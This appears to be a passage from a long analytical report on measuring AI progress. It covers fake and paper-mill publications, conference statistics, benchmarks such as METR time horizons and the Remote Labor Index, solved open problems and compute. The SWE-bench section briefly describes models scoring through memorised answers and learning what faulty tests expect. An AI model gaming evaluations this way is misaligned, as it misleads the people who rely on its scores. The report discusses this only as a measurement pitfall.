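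Some analysts go further and remove all citations between papers from the same country. That penalises large countries. A Chinese AI researcher has far more Chinese papers to cite than a Danish researcher has Danish ones, so the Chinese researcher would cite compatriots more often even if both ignored nationality.

**Counting each citing paper only once per cited author** deals with bulk purchases better. The *August 2026 data-update* to a database of highly cited scientists (Ioannidis, 2026) helps find these purchases by giving each scientist's ratio of citations to citing papers. It also gives counts with and without self-citations and the number of citations from retracted papers. The 50 bought citations came from five papers, a ratio of 10. The correction undercounts citations to people whose papers are legitimately cited together, and a seller could defeat it by spreading 50 citations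 over 50 papers, though that would make each order more expensive to fill.

**Counting only citations from checked sources**, such as journals that Scopus has approved, removes the most citations. An author with 1,000 Google Scholar citations would keep 40 if they resembled the five suspicious authors and 570 if they resembled the comparison group. This gap is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because the researchers found the five through their Google Scholar profiles. Someone who bought citations only in approved journals could pass the check, and the Abu Dhabi seller claimed to work with 22 journals, 14 of them in Scopus.

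Losing 43 percent of ordinary citations is also a serious problem in AI, since many of them come from preprints, where a new method gets its first citations. A forecaster comparing China with the United States can calculate each country's share of citations twice, once from all sources and once from checked sources only. If China leads by a similar margin in both, citations from unchecked sources didn't create its lead. If the margin differs, the forecaster can read a sample of the citing papers found only in the wider count to see whether they are fakes or preprints that no journal has published yet.

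## Building a corrected series and testing it

Citation totals rise with the number of papers, so the paper count needs correcting first. A forecaster who has separate estimates for AI-generated papers, paper-mill papers and false authors still has to combine them.

### Six steps

1. Write down what the series should count, such as papers that report new research on AI methods. Save a dated copy of the database and take every year's figure from it.
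2. Merge each preprint with its published version, and remove records that somebody backdated.
3. Mark every date on which the rules for posting, labelling or indexing papers changed.
4. For each year and each reason for exclusion, estimate a low and a high share of papers to exclude.
5. Estimate how much the excluded groups overlap, and subtract each paper only once.
6. Calculate the lowest and highest growth these estimates allow, and report them as an interval.

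The forecaster should merge duplicate records before applying any percentage, because the percentages refer to papers, not database records. If 1,000 of 10,000 records are duplicates, 9,000 papers remain. If mills produced 10 percent of those papers, the forecaster should subtract 900, not 1,000.

Some structural breaks are easy to correct. A forecaster comparing 2024 with 2026 can exclude from both years the kinds of computer science reviews and position papers that arXiv stopped accepting in late 2025. The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the restriction to other fields, which would require the same correction there. The monthly cap of October 2026 can't be corrected this way because nobody knows which papers it kept out, so it is safer to start a new series from that month.

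The count also needs adjusting for some honest papers. According to 闻乐, arXiv has complained of "salami papers", where authors split one study into several thin papers. If the series is meant to count studies, three papers from the same study should count as one.

The overlap between LLM-written papers and paper-mill papers can matter as much as the estimate for each group. Suppose LLMs wrote 10 percent of papers and mills sold 6 percent. The forecaster should exclude 16 percent if no paper belongs to both groups, but only 10 percent if an LLM wrote every mill paper. Checking a sample of the mill papers for LLM writing would give an estimate of the overlap.

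### September 2026 as an example

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Suppose that between 5 and 40 percent of the 2026 submissions should be excluded, and none of those from 2024.

| Share excluded from September 2026 | Papers left | Growth over two years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,363 | 96% | 40.1% |
| 5% | 38,345 | 86% | 36.5% |
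| 40% | 24,218 | 18% | 8.5% |

arXiv's old trend, from 2016 to 2024, comes to about 20 percent over two years. The corrected interval runs from slightly less than that to more than four times as much. It therefore can't settle whether research sped up. The break-even point is an exclusion of about 39 percent, and with any smaller exclusion the remaining papers grew faster than the old trend. Even then, researchers may have written more papers per project with an LLM's help without doing more research.

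The share of papers to exclude from September 2026 is the input most worth improving, because each additional percentage point lowers estimated two-year growth by about 2 points. The assumption about 2024 matters less. Excluding 5 percent of September 2024 papers as well would move the growth interval to 24–96 percent.

Much of the uncertainty probably comes from how forecasters define the papers to exclude. A forecaster who excludes only papers with no research behind them will end up nearer 5 percent than one who excludes every paper that an LLM mostly wrote. Once the definition is fixed, readers can apply it to a random sample. If they exclude 80 of 400 papers, the share is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 24 percent. Corrected growth is then between 49 and 65 percent, well above the old trend.

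Reading the sample of 400 papers properly would take 800 hours at two hours a paper. Two people should read at least some of the papers to see how often they disagree.

### When a constant share of fakes cancels out

One reply is that none of this is necessary for a growth rate. If 40 percent of the papers were fake in both months, removing them would leave growth at 96 percent, exactly the raw figure. The reply is correct as arithmetic, and it holds however large the share is. When the share changes, the correction is:

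genuine growth factor = recorded growth factor × (1 − later fake share) / (1 − earlier fake share)

The correction matters most for a slowly growing series. The AI Index recorded growth of 6.3 percent for 2024, which is a growth factor (the later total divided by the earlier one) of 1.063. If the fake share rose from 5 to 10 percent during the year, the genuine factor is 1.063 × 0.90 / 0.95, or 1.007, and almost all of the growth disappears. The same rise between the two Septembers would lower arXiv's growth only from 96 to 86 percent.

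The share can change quickly. In human-computer interaction, publishers have retracted 0.5 percent of the papers from 2018 and 47 percent of those from 2022. Ma's argument about the work of checking papers gives a reason to expect such changes. If papers become so numerous or so hard to check that reviewers and moderators can't keep up, more bad papers may get through even if authors are no less honest than before.

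If the share of fake papers climbs to 20 percent and stays there, it inflates growth during the climb but not afterward. Before relying on the later growth figures, a forecaster would have to repeat the earlier sampling each year to show that the share had levelled off.

### Leading conferences as a fixed panel

A forecaster can also start with a narrower count that contains fewer bad papers. The simplest is a fixed panel, a count of papers from the same venues every year, which a paper mill can't inflate by moving to a new journal. The leading AI conferences are an obvious choice because they reject most submissions.

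The table's figures for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) up to 2025 come from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which quotes the organisers' email for 2025. The other figures come from ICML (2026), NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and ICLR (2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
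|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2017 | 1,676 | 434 | 25.9% |
| ICML 2022 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 21.9% |
| ICML 2023 | 6,538 | 1,827 | 27.9% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

ICML received almost 15 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2017, and it accepted 15 times as many. Accepted papers equal submissions multiplied by the acceptance rate, so when the rate barely changes, accepted papers rise with submissions. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts the best 26 percent. The next year it receives the same 10,000 plus another 10,000, all of them worse than anything it accepted before. If it again accepts 26 percent, it accepts 5,200 papers, half of which it would have rejected a year earlier.

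ICML's doubling between 2025 and 2026 could mean that good research doubled or that the standard fell. The NeurIPS chairs believe they kept to their usual standard in 2025, and note that the acceptance rate was in line with earlier years. They also say limited space at the venue played a negligible role. But a steady rate is evidence of a steady standard only if the average submission is as good as it used to be.

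Changes in the acceptance rate can also make the count of accepted papers misleading. From 2022 to 2023, ICML's submissions rose by 16 percent and its accepted papers by 48 percent. Most of the increase in accepted papers came from a higher acceptance rate, so using that count to measure research would have overstated its growth.

Attendance is some evidence that the field really grew. ICML had about 22,800 registrations when the 2026 meeting opened, compared with more than 8,000 attendees in 2025. Attendance depends partly on the number of accepted papers, because authors travel to present them. However, attendance grew by a larger factor than accepted papers, which doubled.

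Adding up submissions from several conferences would count some papers more than once, because authors resubmit rejected papers. If every conference accepted a quarter of submissions at random and authors never gave up, the average paper would be submitted four times. Acceptance rates also need a common denominator. ICLR accepted 27.4 percent of all valid submissions, but authors withdrew 5,042 of those, and it accepted 39 percent of the papers that reached a decision.

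A panel can also change a comparison between countries. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference in Singapore. It reviewed roughly 23,000, nearly twice the previous year's number, according to AAAI's *Vol. 40 No. 47* (2026). About 20,000 submissions, or 69 percent, came from China. In 2024, China produced 29 percent of all AI papers with a known country, so a panel that includes AAAI partly measures where Chinese researchers like to submit.

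### AI-written papers and reviews at the conferences

Growth in ICLR submissions can be corrected to a much narrower range than growth in arXiv's. The detection company Pangram judged 1 percent of ICLR 2026 manuscripts fully AI-generated and found that 9 percent contained more than half AI text, according to a summary of Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, the forum user root puts the previous year's total at 11,672. Excluding 1 to 10 percent of the 2026 papers leaves growth of 51 to 66 percent. This estimate relies on a single detector and on papers from late 2025.

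The share may be higher in other kinds of paper. In its 2026 track for position papers, NeurIPS decided to request evidence of substantial human work for 12.7 percent of submissions. That figure is a poor guide to research papers, because the track allows AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and an opinion piece needs no experiments.

Reviews had changed more than manuscripts. Pangram classed 15,899 of ICLR's reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half. When the company ran its model on reviews from ICLR 2022, the model classed no human reviews as fully AI-generated. That makes false positives unlikely, but the test doesn't measure how many AI-generated reviews the model misses.

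AI reviews can let weak papers through without changing the number accepted. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) gave full papers to nine open-weight LLMs and compared their scores with those of human reviewers. The models typically scored papers 3 to 5 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gap was about 5 points for papers that people rated 3 or below, but 1 point or less for papers rated 7 or above. Raising every score equally would not change which papers a conference picks if it accepts the top quarter. But because AI reviewers raise the scores of weak papers most, a weak paper with an AI reviewer can displace a better one reviewed only by humans.

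Those were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may do better. AAAI gave every paper under full review in 2026 one clearly labelled AI review. Authors and committee members surveyed afterwards preferred the AI reviews to human ones on points such as technical accuracy.

Unreliable reviewing can also increase submissions. When scores are noisy, authors have a reason to submit more borderline papers and hope for luck, as ICML explained when it began asking authors to rank their own submissions. If the acceptance rate stays steady, more submissions lead to more accepted papers.

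The conferences' countermeasures also create structural breaks. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers among their authors had broken its rules on using LLMs. At the usual acceptance rate, about 130 would have been accepted. ICLR rejected every paper in which its staff confirmed an invented reference, after at least three people had checked it. For 2027, ICLR allows each author to submit at most 20 papers, and each new author at most one without an experienced coauthor. The limit of 20 should hardly affect the number of accepted papers, since nobody had more than 20 accepted in 2026, but submission counts for 2027 won't be comparable with those from earlier years.

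### Established authors, working code and topic shares

Counting only papers with an author who published before 2022 excludes most invented authors and first-time buyers of authorship. But nobody can join that group, and some members leave research every year. If 8 percent leave annually and the rest keep writing at the same rate, the series falls by 8 percent a year even if the field is growing. A rolling rule avoids this by requiring an author whose first paper came out at least four years before the one being counted.

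Either version still rises when established authors use LLMs to write more. According to Boboris, open repositories in general are receiving more submissions per author each month.

ICLR's records allow a rough estimate of how much good work such a filter might lose. About 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the programme committee. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors. If both groups withdrew papers equally often, teams with no committee member wrote about 9 percent of the accepted papers, or roughly 460. These shares are approximate, since a quarter of 20 percent would be about 980 papers and ICLR says it rejected 779 without review. ICLR admits that the new limit also gives newcomers a reason to add an established researcher who did none of the work. A fake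 paper with such a coauthor would pass the filter, so it is better to require that the first author have a record.

Papers with working code are harder to fake, provided someone runs the code and gets the reported result. Code alone proves little now that LLMs can write it. A count of papers with code also grows when researchers become more willing to share their code, as they did at the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined. It excludes most theory papers, which often have no code to run.

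Topic shares cancel out any distortion that affects all topics equally, but they depend heavily on how papers are labeled. Other categories roughly doubled, so arXiv's sixfold growth figure for cs.AI would mean that the category's share more than doubled. Contaldi's lower figure would mean that the share hardly changed.

LLMs might also affect the labels by changing the words in abstracts. Lepori and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers map the topics in a set of papers, have an LLM revise the papers, and map the topics again. Because the research is the same, any change in the topics would come from the rewriting. A forecaster could run this test on the AI Index's classifier before trusting small shifts between topics.

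The rolling author filter combined with a hand-checked sample is probably the best of these options for measuring growth in the field as a whole. The filter reduces the number of fake papers with little effort, and the sample gives an estimate of how many remain. The sample should also include removed papers, to show how many genuine newcomers the filter excluded.

### Testing the series against AI capability

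A series is useful for tracking AI progress if its growth speeds up and slows down together with independent measures of capability, or before them. Even a series free of fakes can fail this test. The capability measures must not depend on publications, so Epoch AI's list of notable models, which partly uses citations, doesn't fully qualify.

Perhaps no published study has run this test on a corrected count. Lepori and colleagues suggest comparing keywords, coauthorship and citations before and after generative AI arrived. This would show how publishing changed, but it wouldn't measure what AI systems can do.

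The test should compare yearly changes rather than totals, because almost any two rising series are correlated. The forecaster should also decide in advance how many years capability should lag behind papers. Trying four lags, each with a 5 percent chance of fitting by luck, gives up to a 19 percent chance that at least one will seem to work. The AI Index's totals for 2013 to 2024 give only eleven yearly changes. Separate series for language, vision and robotics, each compared with tests of that ability, would provide more data, but they wouldn't be fully independent, since cheaper computing power can increase both papers and capability in all three.

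A harder test is to predict capability in years that the forecaster held back. For example, the forecaster could use the corrected count up to 2021 to predict capability from 2022 to 2025. This prediction should be more accurate than one based on the raw count and one that only extends capability's past growth. If it is no more accurate than the second, the corrected count has not improved the forecast.

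Since ChatGPT's release, a raw paper count could also fit the capability measures well because better LLMs help people write more papers. Such a count might contain no information about the research that produces better AI. Mathematics papers offer a check, because their number has also surged but few of them are about building AI systems. If their count fits the capability measures as well as the count of AI papers does, both counts probably reflect the use of LLMs.

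## Measuring AI progress by tests and solved problems

If the capability measures that don't depend on publications are good enough, a forecaster could use them instead of a paper count. Four criteria help in comparing them:

- **Closeness to capability.** Does the figure rise when AI systems can do more, and only then?
- **Cost of faking it.** How much would it cost to raise the figure without improving any system?
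- **Coverage of unpublished work.** Does the figure reflect advances that a company keeps secret?
- **Delay.** How long after an advance does the figure change?

A paper count does badly on the first three. Its one strength is speed, at least on arXiv.

### How benchmarks work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. If a company finds a better training method and keeps it secret, outsiders can still use benchmarks to measure the improvement once they can test its models.

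Which models a benchmark can tell apart depends on how hard its questions are. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models near that level precisely, but weak models fail almost all of them and strong models pass almost all of them. Spreading the questions over many difficulty levels covers more models but measures each less precisely. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 5 points with 100.

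Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, it is saturated and can't measure further progress. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years, so tracking AI over a decade requires linking several benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines Epoch AI's data from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark:

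expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark with a steep curve is likely to saturate quickly.

Scores from models tested on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose s is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and an old model scores 73 percent on the first and 50 percent on the second. The second benchmark is then 10 points harder on that scale. If a new model scores 73 percent on the second, it is 10 points more capable than the old one. The formula predicts that the new model would score 88 percent on the first benchmark if tested.

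Benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, scored 78 percent on practice problems for a school mathematics competition but only 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was about 142. GPT-5 nano, about three points lower on the index, scored 8 percent on FrontierMath.

By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, but a forecaster can't tell from a high index value whether a model can do a particular job.

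Lewis (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. A forecaster needs such a scale to say that progress is speeding up. If Lewis is right, the ECI can support the claim that one model is better than another, but a steeper line on its chart is weaker evidence that progress has accelerated.

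A single score also hides uneven skills. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on 2,876 image questions that people find easy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, answering 65.6 percent correctly in at least one of three tries. It solved 83.4 percent of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions. Two of the seven categories supplied 70.9 percent of the questions, so weighting the categories differently could have produced a very different total from the same answers.

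### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time the model takes isn't counted.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For times of one, two and four hours, that is two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and found that 29 percent of the task lengths were supplied by experts because there were no usable timings.

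METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and METR estimates α and β separately for each model. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For example, if α is 3.5 and β is 0.5, the time horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same model should succeed 73 percent of the time on tasks of 32 minutes, and its 80 percent time horizon is about 19 minutes.

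| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The model solved so much of the test that few tasks remained to measure it with. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

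METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20, 2026. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that this progress has also become harder to measure. The GPT-6 Astra value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. The post *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that the faster pace would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, but that evidently hadn't happened by November.

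Cotra, who works at METR, had used the trend in January to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. That is about a working week, so she got the direction right with the help of the measure but was still too cautious.

Nguyen and Fithian dispute that equal steps on METR's scale are equal steps in difficulty. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which better predicted results on held-out tasks. On this curve, difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't challenge the exponential growth in the measured values. Their result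 matters most to anyone who treats each doubling as the same amount of progress.

The other dispute is about the tasks, most of which are self-contained software problems that a program can grade. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

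Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR also rejects that reading. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or contractor, because someone who knows a project well would often finish sooner. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work.

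### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects that people had paid human professionals to do. It counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the record roughly doubled with one release.

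The index gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough, so moderate improvements in AI systems can make scores jump suddenly. A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent therefore doesn't mean the newer system is 17 times as capable. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of such projects, while one that gets each right 92 percent of the time completes 43 percent. A forecaster who saw only the early scores could have missed the improvement that led to the jump.

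The index is still closer to useful work than a set of exam questions, and a good result is hard to fake when the output is judged against a professional's. Anthropic published its figures in an announcement of its own product, so they call for some caution. The effort setting also matters because forecasters should compare scores at a similar cost per project.

### Leaked questions, faulty grading and missing failures

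SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and grades each fix by running tests on the code. It was once a leading measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

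Memorised answers raise a model's score, while faulty tests lower it. Suppose a model can fix 60 percent of the bugs without having seen the answers. If it has also memorised the answers to 10 percent of them, it scores 10 + (0.9 × 60), or 64 percent. A later model with the same skill that has memorised 30 percent scores 72 percent. If faulty tests instead reject a tenth of correct fixes, a model that has memorised nothing scores 54 percent rather than 60, and even a perfect programmer scores only 90. A model that scored above 90 would probably have learned what the faulty tests expect.

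Goodhart's law applies to benchmarks as well as to citations. Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes memorisation harder, but a company can still write similar questions and train on those. That costs more than generating a paper and may produce some real skill, but it improves the score more than the model's general ability.

Developers can also publish only their successes. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures OpenAI tried. Ten successes in 20 attempts would suggest a much stronger model than ten in 1,000.

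### Best performance and consistent performance

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. Researchers at Google ran 18 models six times on every question.

Each question's score was the chance that four of a model's six answers, drawn at random, were all correct. If a model gets five of six right, its ordinary score on that question is 83 percent, but the chance of drawing four correct answers is only 5 in 15, or 33 percent. The score for a family of four questions was the product of these chances, so one wrong answer in 24 can lower it from 100 to 33 percent.

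The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, where every answer had to be right, they averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

About 73 percent of wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its consistency from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision tasks.

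These results don't mean that models are less reliable than people, who answered each original question only once and got 90.8 percent right. Someone who made independent mistakes at that rate would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

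The scores are also lower because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had failed at least once. HumanSightBench also left out questions that models had mastered. Neither test is a fair sample of the questions people find easy, so forecasters should use them to track change from one model to the next. Even that change may look slightly too large at first, because some of the original failures were chance errors that a model wouldn't repeat.

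### Counting solved problems

If a problem is really open, a model can't have learned the answer from its training data. Software can also check many solutions. The program Lean, for example, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

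On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent were special cases. The success rate is therefore 9.3 percent if every result counts and about 6 percent if only full solutions do. Complete Lean proofs came with 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three results and repaired 14.

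A release like this can distort a monthly count of solved problems. Hundreds of problems moved from open to solved on one Tuesday, though the model hadn't improved that much that day. The count also depends on how many problems a company tries and how much computing power it uses on each.

The recorded date of a solution can be wrong. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, the keeper of a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved". According to Quanta Magazine (2026), mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the change only recorded the rediscovery of their solutions. A forecaster should count such problems in the year of the original proof and not credit them to AI.

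A list of problems fixed in advance avoids several of these difficulties. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems includes a program for each problem that checks proposed solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly. When Understanding AI discussed OpenAI's ten results, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems on the list, mostly less interesting ones. The list can't represent all of mathematics, because many important problems require an argument rather than an object that a program can test.

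### The hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, gives the broadest count so far. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top hundred, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The post found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some people suspect this because one example is enough to disprove a general claim. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up 21 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release.

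Ranking problems by mentions gives famous problems more weight than obscure ones, so nobody can inflate the count by solving hundreds of trivial puzzles. But it brings publication data back into the measure, because solving a problem leads people to write papers about it, and those papers raise its rank. Suppose 10 of the hundred most-mentioned problems have solutions. If new papers lift another 15 solved problems into the top hundred and push out 15 unsolved ones, the count rises to 25 even though no more problems have been solved. Finalizing the list before anyone knows which problems will be solved prevents this.

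The list should also be based on older papers, preferably from before ChatGPT's release. LLMs may favour famous problems when they write introductions, as they may favour famous papers when they suggest references. Paper mills and backdated records could also change the ranking of less famous problems. A copy of a database saved in 2022 would avoid all these distortions, but it would leave out problems that became important later.

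Ranking errors are unlikely to explain most of the recent jump. Problems that people solved in earlier decades also attracted papers afterwards, and they never came close to 32 in six months. The jump is strong evidence of progress in mathematics, though not in counting objects or judging research ideas. It includes work by AI systems alone and by people with heavy AI help, so a forecaster who cares about autonomy should record whether a person or an AI supplied the central argument.

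A fixed list of problems eventually runs out, much as a benchmark saturates. With 68 problems left, AI systems that solved half of the remaining ones every six months would solve 34, then 17, then 8 or 9. The number solved in each period would fall even though the systems kept solving the same share of increasingly hard problems.

### Applying the four criteria

The table gives a rough judgment of each measure.

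| Measure | Closeness to capability | Cost of faking it | Unpublished work it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark | Good for the skill tested | Low if the questions are public, higher if private | Secret methods in any model that testers can use | Days, until it saturates |
| ECI | Broad, but hides uneven skills | Higher, because it takes many tests | The same | Until a model has taken enough benchmarks |
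| Time horizon | Good for software tasks with clear answers | High, because METR runs the tests and looks for cheating | The same | At least one to two weeks |
| Remote Labor Index | Good for freelance projects | High, because the work must match a professional's | The same | Until someone has judged the projects |
| Solved open problems | Good for mathematics | Very high with a checked proof | Unreleased models too, if the company publishes the result | Days to years |

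The delay can be longer than the table shows because testers don't evaluate every model. METR sometimes skips a release, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable systems.

Unreleased models are the largest gap in these measures. On November 20, 2026, the day METR published its update, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. METR's update covered public models, so it couldn't have measured those. Outsiders learned from the proof that Anthropic had systems capable of such work, but Anthropic decided when to reveal it.

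## Measuring AI progress by computing power, cost, patents and use

A company can hide an unreleased model more easily than the chips that trained it. Forecasters therefore also track AI's inputs, such as computing power, and its economic results, such as revenue. None of these figures directly measures what AI systems can do, but some are far harder to fake than a paper.

### Estimating training compute

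Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The developers of many leading models no longer disclose it, so Epoch AI estimates it. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch bases its estimate either on the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or on the model's design and training data. If it can't use either method, it infers the figure by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

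Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb for LLMs is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips for 65 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that speed, this estimate matches the first, but at 30 percent it falls to 2.7 × 10^25. Outsiders rarely know that percentage, so an estimate can easily be off by a quarter.

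A forecaster can't use compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores to test whether compute predicts capability, because inferring them requires assuming that it does.

Missing disclosures can also make a growing quantity look flat. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped reporting them for several of their largest models. Even when reported, size is an imperfect guide to capability. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this performance to more careful selection of training data.

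### The world's computing capacity

Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025 it equalled that of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons. The estimate relies on chip companies' revenue, their financial disclosures and analysts' reports.

Part of the total's growth in 2024 comes from counting more companies, because figures for Nvidia and Google start in 2022 and those for other companies start in 2024. The total is also cumulative, so a company that sold the same number of chips every year would double its total in the second year and increase it by half in the third.

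The quarterly totals rose 3.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025 but only 2.5-fold over the calendar year. The fourth quarter added about 0.5 million H100-equivalents, after 3.9 million in the third, so its data are probably incomplete. Figures from Stanford HAI, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* and Epoch AI's page of trends show that other measures of computing power grow at different rates.

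| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity since 2022 (Stanford HAI) | 3.3-fold |
| World computing capacity, latest year (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 2.6-fold |
| World capacity to run AI agents, latest year (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 4.6-fold |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold |
| Cost of training a model (Epoch AI) | 3.5-fold |
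| Anthropic's spending on computing power (Epoch AI) | 4-fold |

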